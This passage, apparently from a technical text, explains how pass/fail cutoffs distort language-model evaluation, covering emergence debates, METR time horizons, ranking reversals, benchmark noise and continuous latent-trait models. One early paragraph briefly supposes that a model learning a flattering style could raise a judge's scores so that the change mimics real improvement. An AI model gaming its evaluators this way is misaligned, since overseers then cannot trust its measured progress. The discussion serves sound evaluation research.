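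A third grade does. Suppose the judge also separates scores below 0.4 from those between 0.4 and 0.6. The respondent with the wider spread has 31 per cent of its scores in the bottom grade, and the other has 7 per cent. In general, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points on the standard normal curve that match the shares of scores below the boundaries $c_1$ and $c_2$. Then

$$\sigma = \frac{c_2-c_1}{z_2-z_1}, \qquad \mu = c_1-\sigma z_1$$

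Two boundaries give two equations for two unknowns, while one boundary gives only one.

Cole proves a version of this for judges that apply several criteria at once. If the scores on all criteria are jointly normal, two score distributions produce the same pass/fail verdicts exactly when one is a stretch of the other, possibly by a different factor for each criterion. The pattern of agreement between criteria can't reveal a stretch, because a stretch leaves the correlations unchanged. Adding a third grade to a criterion forces that criterion's factor to be 1, provided the boundaries between grades stay fixed. Without the normal assumption, any change that keeps scores in the same order and leaves the boundaries in place produces the same grades, so extra grades narrow the possibilities but can't reveal every change within a grade.

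To test this, Cole used outputs from a small language model in training on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and SciBench, a set of university science problems. A larger model graded each output 0, 0.5 or 1 on seven criteria, and the pass/fail version counted 0.5 as a fail. Cole fitted a normal model to 8,192 early outputs from each benchmark and then stretched one criterion at a time, which gave 14 cases. The distribution of pass/fail verdicts stayed the same in every case, as the theorem implies, while the distribution of three-level grades changed in all 14. At a stretch of 1.5, a test on 1,024 outputs with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate detected the change in the three-level grades in at least 96.5 per cent of simulations on MATH and 97.7 per cent on SciBench.

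These detection rates are a best case because the test used the exact distributions, which a real monitor would have to estimate. Cole also constructed the stretches artificially, so the experiment shows that three grades can reveal such a change, but not that training often produces one. The middle grade held about 17 per cent of the ratings on each benchmark, and a stretch would be harder to detect with a judge that rarely used that grade.

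Cole also checked whether ordinary improvement during training looks like a change in one shared quality that moves all the criteria together. This assumption roughly fitted MATH and SciBench. On MATH, it predicted the later shares of each grade with an error of 0.119, compared with 0.322 for predicting no change. On HealthBench, the medical benchmark, its error was 0.142, worse than the 0.106 for predicting no change. Cole suggests that training improves the HealthBench criteria separately because clinical tasks vary so much. The theorem about stretches holds without a shared quality, but the model then can't separate real progress on HealthBench from distortion.

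Even with continuous scores, a change looks like a real improvement if it raises the score on every criterion in proportion to how strongly that criterion reflects the shared quality. A model that learns a flattering style might raise its scores in this way. Cole constructed two hypothetical models whose three-grade results were identical in every combination of seven grades, although their implied accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Only outside evidence, such as an answer key or a second judge, could distinguish them. Four searches through real outputs found no such match.

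### Smooth progress that looks sudden

A cutoff can turn a steady rise in scores across a series of language models into a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, gives the simplest case. A single score rises in proportion to the logarithm of model size, and the pass/fail mark switches from 0 to 1 when the score crosses the cutoff.

With many items, how sharply the pass rate jumps depends on the spread of the scores. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and their average rises by 0.05 each time the model doubles in size. The pass rate climbs from 2 to 98 per cent as the average moves from two standard deviations below the cutoff to two above. This takes 16 doublings if the standard deviation is 0.2 but only two if it is 0.025, even though the average improves at the same rate in both cases.

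A latent-trait model partly undoes this distortion. As the average score rises by one standard deviation at a time, the pass rate rises in very uneven steps, from 2 to 16, 50, 84 and 98 per cent. The log-odds of a pass, which set ability in the Rasch model when all items are equally difficult, rise in much more even steps, from -3.8 to -1.7, 0, 1.7 and 3.8. But a language model that passes no items still has no finite ability estimate, however much its scores have improved.

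Researchers argued over this effect in the early 2020s while comparing models of the GPT-3 generation. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities were absent in smaller models and appeared suddenly in larger ones, and called these abilities emergent. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that the three replotted the results with continuous metrics and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist.

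Exact-match scoring can make steady progress look sudden, even without a cutoff on a continuous score. An answer passes only if every token (a word or piece of a word) is right. If an answer has 20 tokens and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{20}$. As $p$ rises from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, this probability rises from 0.08 per cent to 1.2, 12 and 82 per cent. An evaluator who tracked only exact matches would see almost no progress for a long time and then a rapid rise, even if the share of correct tokens had grown steadily throughout.

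*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) examines why scores on particular benchmarks are much harder to predict than training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text and falls predictably with scale. The paper follows multiple-choice scores through the steps that turn the log-likelihood of the right answer into accuracy, and finds that the relation with scale weakens along the way. Much of the weakening comes from comparing the right answer with the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.02 to 0.04, but also raises that of the only listed alternative from 0.01 to 0.05. The log-likelihood of the right answer has improved, but its share of the two probabilities has fallen from 67 to 44 per cent, and the mark has changed from pass to fail. That share is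 a continuous score, so in this example the improvement is lost before anyone applies a pass/fail rule.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) provides the strongest evidence against the metric explanation. Du and colleagues tested training checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark. They measured accuracy, the correct-option probability and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. All three measures started to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level, so the tipping point remained even with continuous scores. However, the Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so this result doesn't rule out a smoother rise in the log-likelihood of the right answer.

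*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks on which changing the metric doesn't remove the jumps, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script. It also criticises a statistic that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to identify emergence. If four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, their emergence score is 8.5, which is the range of 85 points divided by the median step of 10. This is below the threshold for emergence, even though performance clearly jumps between 20 and 90 per cent.

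Later experiments on small models also found sudden changes in continuous measurements. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained to add numbers from different random starting points. Their exact-match scores formed separate clusters for successful and unsuccessful models. To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had caused the clusters, the researchers switched to a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token in the answer, and still found clusters. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, several continuous measures, including word length and the vocabulary a model uses, changed abruptly at the same point in training.

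A jump in pass rates is therefore weak evidence of a jump in ability. Evaluators can check whether ability jumped if they have kept the continuous scores, but not from the pass/fail marks alone.

### How METR turns scores into time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, the 50 per cent time horizon, which depends partly on cutoffs. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, ranging from choosing between files, which takes a person seconds, to research projects that take a working day or more.

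Each task has a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. Most tasks allow only 0 or 1, but some have continuous scores, such as making a program faster or reducing a model's prediction error. Kwa and colleagues convert each continuous score to success or failure using a threshold chosen for that task to represent human performance. For HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks, the threshold is the target that human testers had to reach. For RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research problems, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Those people could use AI tools, which may have raised the threshold.

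Each model attempts a task about eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the success rates:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is close to the two-parameter latent-trait model, with $\log h$ as ability and $\log t$ as difficulty. The main differences are that METR takes difficulty from human times instead of estimating it from models' results, and that it fits a separate slope for each model instead of each task. METR (2026), a methods note from March 2026, describes the same pass/fail scoring and curve.

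The choice of threshold can change the horizon a great deal. Suppose we use only eight-hour tasks, and a model's scores on them have the same normal distribution as the human testers' scores. If the threshold is the human average, the model succeeds half the time and its horizon is eight hours. If the threshold is one standard deviation higher, the model succeeds 16 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, close to the slope implied by the horizons that Kwa and colleagues report for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the curve gives a horizon of 1.5 hours. A threshold one standard deviation below the average gives a horizon of 42 hours. The effect is much smaller in METR's full analysis, because most tasks have no adjustable threshold and all of them contribute to the curve.

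Thresholds at human level also hide partial progress. Kwa and colleagues note that the models of early 2025 usually got a zero on RE-Bench however far they had progressed, because they were still below the human average. When Kwa and colleagues used the continuous scores directly, in a slightly different version of their analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon came out at nearly two hours, compared with 59 minutes in the main results. They thought this version captured more information from the eight-hour tasks but overstated the horizons of recent models, since an average score of 0.5 is usually easier to reach than human-level performance in half of all attempts. For example, a model that scores 0.5 on every attempt has a success rate of 0 if the threshold is 0.8, but its average score puts it exactly at the 50 per cent point of the curve.

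The two versions therefore measure different things, and doubling the horizon doesn't correct an error. Continuous scoring could also distort the trend over time, because longer tasks are more often scored continuously. Even so, Kwa and colleagues found that progress in 2024 and early 2025 looked faster than the long-run trend under either kind of scoring. If thresholds change every model's horizon by the same factor, they don't affect the growth rate. A factor of two then moves the date at which models reach a given horizon by one doubling time, about seven months in the 2025 analysis.

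A few tasks scored with a threshold can still greatly affect a single model's result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the current version of the suite, which has 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or longer and five from RE-Bench. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the success rates on four of the RE-Bench tasks rose from 0 to 100 per cent, 25 to 100, 25 to 86, and 50 to 100. When METR removed all the publicly available tasks, including those from RE-Bench, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributes this drop almost entirely to RE-Bench.

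The rise from 0 to 100 per cent could reflect a large improvement in the underlying scores or a small one that happened to cross the threshold. Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at optimisation tasks, so the improvement may well be large, but we can't tell from the success rates alone. Similarly, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. On tasks with continuous scores, repeated failures may include attempts that nearly reached the threshold and others that achieved nothing.

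A stricter threshold doesn't always shorten the estimated horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper without failures on easy tasks. By the same logic, stricter thresholds on short tasks could lengthen a strong model's horizon, though most short tasks are already scored pass/fail.

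Converting ability to hours can magnify small changes in success rates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take people 30 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily with human time outside that range. If a model's horizon is between 2 and 30 minutes, a slight change in its estimated ability, including one caused by a different threshold, can move the horizon by many minutes.

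METR's estimates at the top of the scale have the same problem as the estimate for the respondent that passed all three items. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the upper end of its curve. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities of public models as getting harder to measure.

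## What a cutoff does to the ranking of models

A cutoff can systematically reverse the order of two models, when the one with the higher average score has the lower pass rate. It can also make the ranking unstable, so that the order of two close models depends on which items are in the test. Adding items reduces the instability but makes a systematic reversal more certain.

### When pass rates reverse the order

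A cutoff can reverse the order of two models' average scores only if their curves of pass rate against cutoff cross. If one model's curve is never below the other's, no cutoff ranks that model second, although some may produce a tie. That model also has the higher average, because the average is the area under the curve. If the curves cross, each model ranks first at some cutoffs, so at least one cutoff puts the model with the higher average in second place.

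For normally distributed scores, two models have the same pass rate when the cutoff is equally many standard deviations above both means. If the means are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, this happens at

$$c = \frac{\mu_1\sigma_2-\mu_2\sigma_1}{\sigma_2-\sigma_1}$$

Suppose a steady model's scores average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and an erratic model's scores average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.20. With a cutoff of 0.5, the steady model passes 84 per cent of the items and the erratic one 60 per cent. At 0.65, both pass 31 per cent. Above that, the ranking is reversed, and at 0.8 the steady model passes 2 per cent and the erratic one 11 per cent.

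If the erratic model's standard deviation were 0.11, the curves would cross at 1.1, beyond the top of the scale, and no usable cutoff would reverse the two models' ranking. With equal standard deviations, the curves never cross. Reversals are therefore mainly a risk when models have similar averages but differ in consistency.

Fitting a latent-trait model to the pass/fail marks doesn't correct a ranking that the cutoff reversed. When two language models take the same items, the Rasch model always gives the higher ability estimate to the one with more passes.

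### A cutoff that preserves the overall average

A fixed cutoff such as 0.5 suits some metrics badly, so Maia Polo and colleagues choose a separate one for each dataset in their tinyBenchmarks method. They set it so that the number of passes roughly equals the sum of the scores, over all the items and all the models they use for calibration:

$$\sum_{i,l}\mathbb{1}[Y_{il}\ge c]\;\approx\;\sum_{i,l}Y_{il}$$

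Here $Y_{il}$ is the score of model $l$ on item $i$, and the left-hand side counts the scores that reach the cutoff. With this cutoff, the overall pass rate matches the overall average score. For example, if ROUGE scores are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5, their average is 0.4, so the cutoff is 0.42, which 40 per cent of the scores reach.

However, matching the overall average doesn't preserve the average of each model. Here are two models on four items:

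| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average score | Pass rate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

A cutoff of 0.5 satisfies the rule exactly, because the eight scores add up to 4 and the cutoff gives four passes. But A's pass rate is 0.30 above its average score and B's is 0.30 below, so the two errors cancel in the total. A has the higher pass rate only for cutoffs above 0.40 and up to 0.55. Every cutoff that satisfies the rule lies in that range, so the rule always ranks these two models in the wrong order.

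The final estimates in tinyBenchmarks are better protected than this example suggests, because the method uses pass/fail marks only to fit the latent-trait model. Suppose a new model has taken 100 items from a large dataset. The method makes one estimate of its average on the whole dataset from its raw scores alone. It makes another by keeping those raw scores and filling in the remaining items with the pass probabilities that the latent-trait model predicts. It then combines the two, giving the raw-score estimate a weight of

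$$\lambda = \frac{b^2}{\sigma^2/n+b^2}$$

and the other estimate the rest. In this formula, which applies to randomly chosen items, $n$ is the number of items taken and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the raw scores across items. The quantity $b$ is the latent-trait model's average error on models that were not used to fit it.

With $\sigma = 0.2$, $n = 100$ and $b = 0.02$, the raw scores get half the weight. If the latent-trait model's typical error $b$ were 0.30, the raw scores would get more than 99 per cent. But $b$ is an average over many language models, so large errors on a few of them barely raise it. If A and B were among those few and the raw scores had half the weight, the estimates for A and B would be about 0.60 and 0.40, still in the wrong order.

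With 100 items per dataset, the best versions of the method kept the average error to about 2 per cent on all four benchmarks tested, including MMLU. Three of the benchmarks included continuous scores. Some datasets in the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM Lite are scored between 0 and 1, in HELM Lite with metrics such as F1, which measures word overlap. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 grades how strongly it prefers a model's answer to a baseline's. The cutoff evidently did not prevent accurate estimates. But none of the six methods that Maia Polo and colleagues compared fitted a latent-trait model to the continuous scores, so we don't know whether that would have worked better.

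An average error of 2 points is small for a score, but it can be enough to put models in the wrong order. If the errors are normal and independent, two models whose true averages differ by 2 points come out in the right order only about 71 per cent of the time.

### Noise and ties

Even when a cutoff preserves the expected order of two models, it makes any one test more likely to rank them wrongly. The table again uses two models whose expected scores are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, with each model answering 100 items. It shows how often the test ranks them correctly if their scores are normally distributed.

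| Correlation between the models' scores | Scoring | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Continuous | 76% | 0% | 24% |
| 0 | Cutoff halfway between the means | 69% | 5% | 26% |
| 0 | Cutoff two standard deviations higher | 50% | 19% | 31% |
| 0.8 | Continuous | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| 0.8 | Cutoff halfway between the means | 78% | 6% | 16% |

With the high cutoff, each model passes only two or three items out of 100, so the models often pass the same number and get the same Rasch ability. Breaking the ties at random would raise the chance of the right order from 50 to 60 per cent, still well below the 76 per cent for continuous scores.

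The same items tend to be hard for different models, so two models' scores on a test are correlated across items. Much of the variation between items therefore cancels out in the difference between their scores. A cutoff weakens this effect by lowering the correlation. With the arcsine formula that MacCallum and colleagues give, a correlation of 0.8 between continuous scores becomes 0.59 between pass/fail marks.

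The two models then get the same mark on about 80 of the 100 items, so these items don't help to rank them. The order depends on the other 20 or so, of which the better model passes about 12 and the weaker one about 8. A comparison of continuous scores uses the differences on all 100 items. In this example, the cutoff keeps 64 per cent of the information about a single model's score, but only 31 per cent of the information about the difference between the models.

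Scoring a multiple-choice item by whether the model's most probable option is correct causes similar instability. Suppose the right option has a probability of 0.40 and the strongest wrong one 0.39. If 0.01 moves from the right option to the wrong one, the score drops from 1 to 0. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) reports this effect in eight versions of a 410-million-parameter model trained with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. Scores varied most across seeds on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge, three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science.

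Part of that difference between benchmarks arose because the variance of a pass/fail mark depends on the model's accuracy. The variance is 0.25 if the model is right half the time but only 0.19 if it guesses among four options, so benchmarks on which a model is guessing show less noise. According to the analysis, the remaining noise on the three benchmarks arises because some wrong options are almost as probable as the right one, so small differences between training runs change which option is most probable.

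### Accuracy and likelihood on the same models

Developers of language models face this problem when they choose training data. They often train a small model on each candidate dataset, rank the small models on benchmarks, and train the large model on the dataset that ranked highest. Several teams have tested whether accuracy or a continuous measure based on likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the text of the right answer, gives the more dependable ranking.

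In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed. They divided the average score on each benchmark by its standard deviation across the ten models. Replacing the usual pass/fail score with a continuous measure raised this ratio from 46 to 382 on ARC-Challenge, from 7 to 124 on HumanEval, a programming test, and from 8 to 15 on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

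These ratios exaggerate the benefit for rankings, because they don't measure how far apart different models score. On MMLU, the ten models answered 26 per cent of the four-option questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve. The ratio was still 52 for accuracy and 348 for probabilities. Adding 1 to every score would raise both ratios without making any two models easier to tell apart.

Madaan and colleagues also used Kendall's tau to measure how steadily scores improved during training. Continuous measures usually had a higher tau. Using them raised it from 0.79 to 0.98 on HumanEval, but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.30 on GSM8K. On MMLU, switching to probabilities raised tau only from 0.09 to 0.15. Having models complete the text of the answer instead of picking a letter raised it to 0.95, even with accuracy as the score.

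For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the small models' results correctly predicted which one would give the higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters. They call the share of correct predictions decision accuracy. Without ties, it is Kendall's tau rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so 50 per cent corresponds to a tau of 0. Ranking the datasets by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models got about 80 per cent of the pairs right.

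For most small model sizes, the likelihood of the right answer predicted the final ranking at least as well as accuracy did, and it did better on five of the ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Avoiding pass/fail marks doesn't seem to explain the gain by itself, because correct-option probability, which also depends on the wrong options, is continuous but followed much the same pattern as accuracy. The total likelihood of all the options predicted the ranking about as well as the likelihood of the right answer alone.

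That total can't measure whether a model knows the right answer. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may reflect how much text on the subject the model has seen, which would help predict the better dataset. As the compute used for the small models approached that of the final ones, accuracy and correct-option probability tended to overtake likelihood.

Likelihood helped more clearly on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, which were too hard for the small models. Ranking the small models by accuracy was little better than chance at predicting which of a pair would be more accurate at 1 billion parameters. Ranking them by the likelihood of a correct solution was right for about 80 per cent of pairs, so the continuous measure captured real differences that the pass/fail scores missed. On two mathematics benchmarks, likelihood brought no such gain, and decision accuracy exceeded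 80 per cent only when Magnusson and colleagues also ranked the large models by likelihood.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 30 benchmarks and used a better ratio than the one from 2024. The signal is the largest gap between any two models' scores, and the noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over the last few checkpoints (saved versions) from its training. The paper divides both by the average score before taking the ratio. Across benchmarks, this signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.79 with decision accuracy.

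The continuous measure is bits per byte, the negative log-likelihood of the right answer divided by its length in bytes. The table compares it with each benchmark's usual score, such as accuracy or the share of problems solved. Decision accuracy here means how well results from models with 150 million parameters predicted the ranking at 1 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
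|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| BBH | 3.6 | 2.5 | 64.7% | 55.0% |
| Average score over 30 benchmarks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

The improvement in the last row corresponds to a rise in Kendall's tau from 0.54 to 0.67. Heineman and colleagues report that bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90 per cent of the benchmarks. A better signal-to-noise ratio doesn't guarantee a better ranking. On CommonsenseQA, the ratio rose almost eightfold while decision accuracy fell slightly.

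The size of the gains is hard to interpret because Heineman and colleagues use the same measure for the small and large models when they calculate decision accuracy. In the bits-per-byte columns, the small models therefore predict which large model has the better bits per byte, not which one solves more problems. Much of the rise on GSM8K from 46 to 77 per cent may come from choosing this easier target, since likelihood did not predict accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks in DataDecide. The gains on programming are more convincing because DataDecide found similar ones with accuracy as the target.

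Bits per byte also measures something different from the score that a cutoff turned into a pass or fail. On a multiple-choice question, it ignores the wrong options. On a programming problem, it measures the probability of one reference solution, whereas the usual score records whether the model's own program works. The comparison therefore reflects both the benefit of a continuous scale and the effect of measuring something else.

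Developers can reduce some of the noise while keeping the same metric. In a separate test with models of 60 million parameters, Heineman and colleagues averaged the scores of the last five checkpoints for both the small and the large models. For the average over 30 benchmarks, this raised decision accuracy from 62 to 77 per cent with the usual scores, but only from 69 to 71 per cent with bits per byte. On most individual benchmarks, bits per byte still gave higher decision accuracy.

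The usual scores also become more informative once models can solve some of the problems. On the competition problems in Minerva MATH, the signal-to-noise ratio of these scores was 2.3 for models of about 1.5 billion parameters and 9.3 for models of about 7 billion. The case for using likelihood is therefore strongest with small models on hard benchmarks, where almost every answer fails.

A continuous measure can also predict benchmark performance poorly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which reuses the DataDecide models, notes that small models' accuracy is often noisy or at chance, but that their loss on generic text, a continuous measure, is a poor predictor too.

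### Choosing items for human evaluation

Continuous scores can also help evaluators choose which items to use for a ranking. Human ratings of translations and summaries are expensive, so evaluators usually collect them for only some items. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) looked for small sets of items on which human raters would rank models in the same order as on the full test.

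One of their methods fits a latent-trait curve directly to the scores from an automatic metric:

$$\hat r = \frac{u}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

This is the two-parameter logistic curve with a predicted score $\hat r$ in place of the pass probability and an upper limit $u$, the highest score the item allows. The method then picks the items with the largest product of difficulty and discrimination. This favours hard items, because an item of average difficulty ($b = 0$) gets a product of zero however sharply it separates models.

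Zouhar and colleagues tested the method on nine language pairs from WMT23, a translation competition, using 5 to 50 per cent of the items. They measured agreement with the full ranking by soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the statistical confidence that one model beats another on the chosen items with the confidence on all items. The table also includes a simpler method, which picks items on which the automatic metric ranks the models much as it does over the whole test.

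| How items are chosen | Soft pairwise accuracy | Items needed to match random choice |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.6% | 100% |
| Difficulty times discrimination | 92.6% | 87% |
| Agreement with the metric's overall ranking | 93.4% | 71% |

The latent-trait method beat choosing items at random but not the simpler method, which also uses the metric's full scores. Choosing items by difficulty or discrimination alone was worse than random, at 89.0 and 88.7 per cent respectively. On SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries, the latent-trait method needed 99.5 per cent as many items as random choice, while the simpler method needed 71 per cent.

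Zouhar and colleagues fitted the continuous scores because a cutoff loses information, but they did not test their method with binarised scores. The improvement over random choice therefore shows that automatic scores help to select items, but it does not show that continuous scores do this better than pass/fail marks. Zouhar and colleagues also describe the cutoff in tinyBenchmarks as a fixed 0.5, although Maia Polo and colleagues adjust it for each dataset.

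The quality of the metric mattered. The results in the table use MetricX-23, which was trained on human ratings and was one of the best translation metrics available at the time. When Zouhar and colleagues used BLEU or chrF, which measure text overlap, the selected items were no better than a random sample and sometimes worse.

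## Latent-trait models for continuous scores

In a pass/fail model, the logistic curve gives the probability of a pass at each level of ability. A model for continuous scores can keep the curve and treat its height as the expected score:

$$E[X] = \mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

If an item has discrimination 1 and difficulty 0, a respondent of ability 1 has a 73 per cent chance of passing under the pass/fail model and an expected score of 0.73 under the continuous-score model. The continuous-score model also needs a response distribution, with at least one parameter for its width, to describe how scores spread around the expected value. The choice of distribution determines how much each score counts towards the ability estimate and whether the model can be used with scores of exactly 0 or 1.

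### Scores with a few grades

A judge that rates answers from 1 to 5 produces too few values for a continuous distribution and too many for pass/fail. Samejima's graded response model of 1969 treats each boundary between grades as a separate cutoff:

$$P(X \ge j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_j)}}, \qquad j = 2,\dots,5$$

The difficulties $b_2$ to $b_5$ rise with the grade, and the discrimination $a$ is the same at every boundary. The probability of a particular grade is the difference between two neighbouring curves. Suppose $a=1$ and the four difficulties are -2, -0.5, 0.5 and 2. A respondent of ability 0.5 gets at least a 2 with probability 0.92, at least a 3 with probability 0.73, at least a 4 with probability 0.50, and a 5 with probability 0.18. The probabilities of the grades from 1 to 5 are therefore 0.08, 0.19, 0.23, 0.32 and 0.18.

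Each item needs five parameters, and if a judge rarely gives some grade, there is little data for estimating the boundaries next to it. Li and Shin (2025), in *An Extended Two-Parameter Logistic Item Response Model to Handle Continuous Responses*, had this problem with a critical thinking test in which 3,502 participants each took 24 of 94 items, scored from 0 to 4. Of the 470 combinations of item and grade, 35 occurred fewer than ten times. Li and Shin compared a close relative of the graded response model, also with five parameters per item, with a continuous model that had three per item. For the continuous model, they converted the grades to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The typical error in predicting held-out grades was 1.00 grades for the five-parameter model and 0.92 for the continuous model. Both models used the same five grades, so the continuous model probably did better because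 it had fewer parameters to estimate.

### Samejima's continuous response model

*Homogeneous Case of the Continuous Response Model* (Samejima, 1973) extended the graded model to an unlimited number of grades, so that every possible cutoff $c$ has its own difficulty $b_c$. A single ability explains the pass rates at all cutoffs together, so the ability estimate no longer depends on a choice of cutoff.

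In the most common version, the log-odds of the score follow a normal distribution, so the score itself has what statisticians call a logit-normal distribution:

$$\log\frac{X}{1-X} = a(\theta-b)+\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The log-odds convert a score between 0 and 1 into an unbounded number. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.7 becomes 0.85 and 0.99 becomes 4.60. The difficulty at cutoff $c$ is $b_c = b + \frac{1}{a}\log\frac{c}{1-c}$. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, an item has difficulty 0 at a cutoff of 0.5 and 1.39 at a cutoff of 0.8.

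Each score contributes information $a^2/\sigma^2$, whatever the respondent's ability. Taking log-odds of the scores and the cutoff preserves their order, so the same scores pass. The earlier relative efficiencies for normal scores therefore apply here, with the cutoff's distance from the mean measured on the log-odds scale.

The logistic curve gives the median score in this model, and the mean lies somewhat closer to 0.5. A more serious weakness is that log-odds stretch the ends of the scale, so a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 counts as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.67. That can make sense for a correct-option probability, because the first rise halves the chance of a wrong answer. On a 100-point rubric, though, the model treats a one-point gain the same as a 17-point gain.

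### Beta models

A Beta distribution covers the range between 0 and 1 directly, so the scores need no transformation. In terms of its mean $\mu$ and a precision $\nu$,

$$X \sim \text{Beta}\big(\mu\nu,\ (1-\mu)\nu\big), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(X) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\nu+1}$$

A higher precision keeps the scores closer to their mean. At a mean of 0.5, a precision of 2 spreads the scores evenly from 0 to 1, and a precision of 10 gives a standard deviation of 0.15. As the precision approaches 0, nearly all scores lie close to 0 or 1, and the model behaves like a pass/fail model.

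Li and Shin use this form, with the two-parameter logistic curve as the mean and a separate precision for each item. In their simulations, they could estimate all three item parameters with little bias from 250 respondents, the smallest number they tried. Few studies of language models have that many respondents.

The information in one score is

$$I(\theta) = a^2\mu^2(1-\mu)^2\,\nu^2\big[\psi_1(\mu\nu)+\psi_1((1-\mu)\nu)\big]$$

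where $\psi_1$ is a standard function called the trigamma function. With a precision of 10, a score contributes $2.77a^2$ when ability equals difficulty, 11 times as much as a pass/fail mark with the same mean. When the expected score is only 0.02, the Beta score still contributes $1.01a^2$, while the mark contributes $0.02a^2$.

The advantage on very hard items depends on distinguishing very small scores. With a mean of 0.02 and a precision of 10, about 43 per cent of scores fall below 0.001, and a metric that rounds to two decimals would report them all as 0. Li and Shin warn that treating rounded scores as continuous may overstate the information they contain.

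Noel and Dauvier proposed an earlier Beta model in 2007. They described a score as a balance between two forces, one pulling it towards 1 and the other towards 0. In its simplest form, their model is

$$X \sim \text{Beta}\big(e^{(\theta-b)/2},\ e^{-(\theta-b)/2}\big)$$

The mean is the Rasch curve, but the precision depends on the distance between ability and difficulty. The precision is 2 when they are equal, which spreads the scores evenly over the whole range, and 7.5 when they are 4 apart. The software manual *Fit Bounded Continuous Item Response Theory Models to Data* (Molenaar, 2026) adds a discrimination and a dispersion parameter for each item. Even then, each item's scores must vary most at middling abilities and less towards the extremes, a pattern that real metrics need not follow.

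### Beta models with ability between 0 and 1

Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues (2019), in *β³-IRT*, put ability and difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, like the scores themselves. (β³ is read "beta-three".) Their model is

$$X \sim \text{Beta}\left(\left(\frac{\theta}{b}\right)^{a},\ \left(\frac{1-\theta}{1-b}\right)^{a}\right)$$

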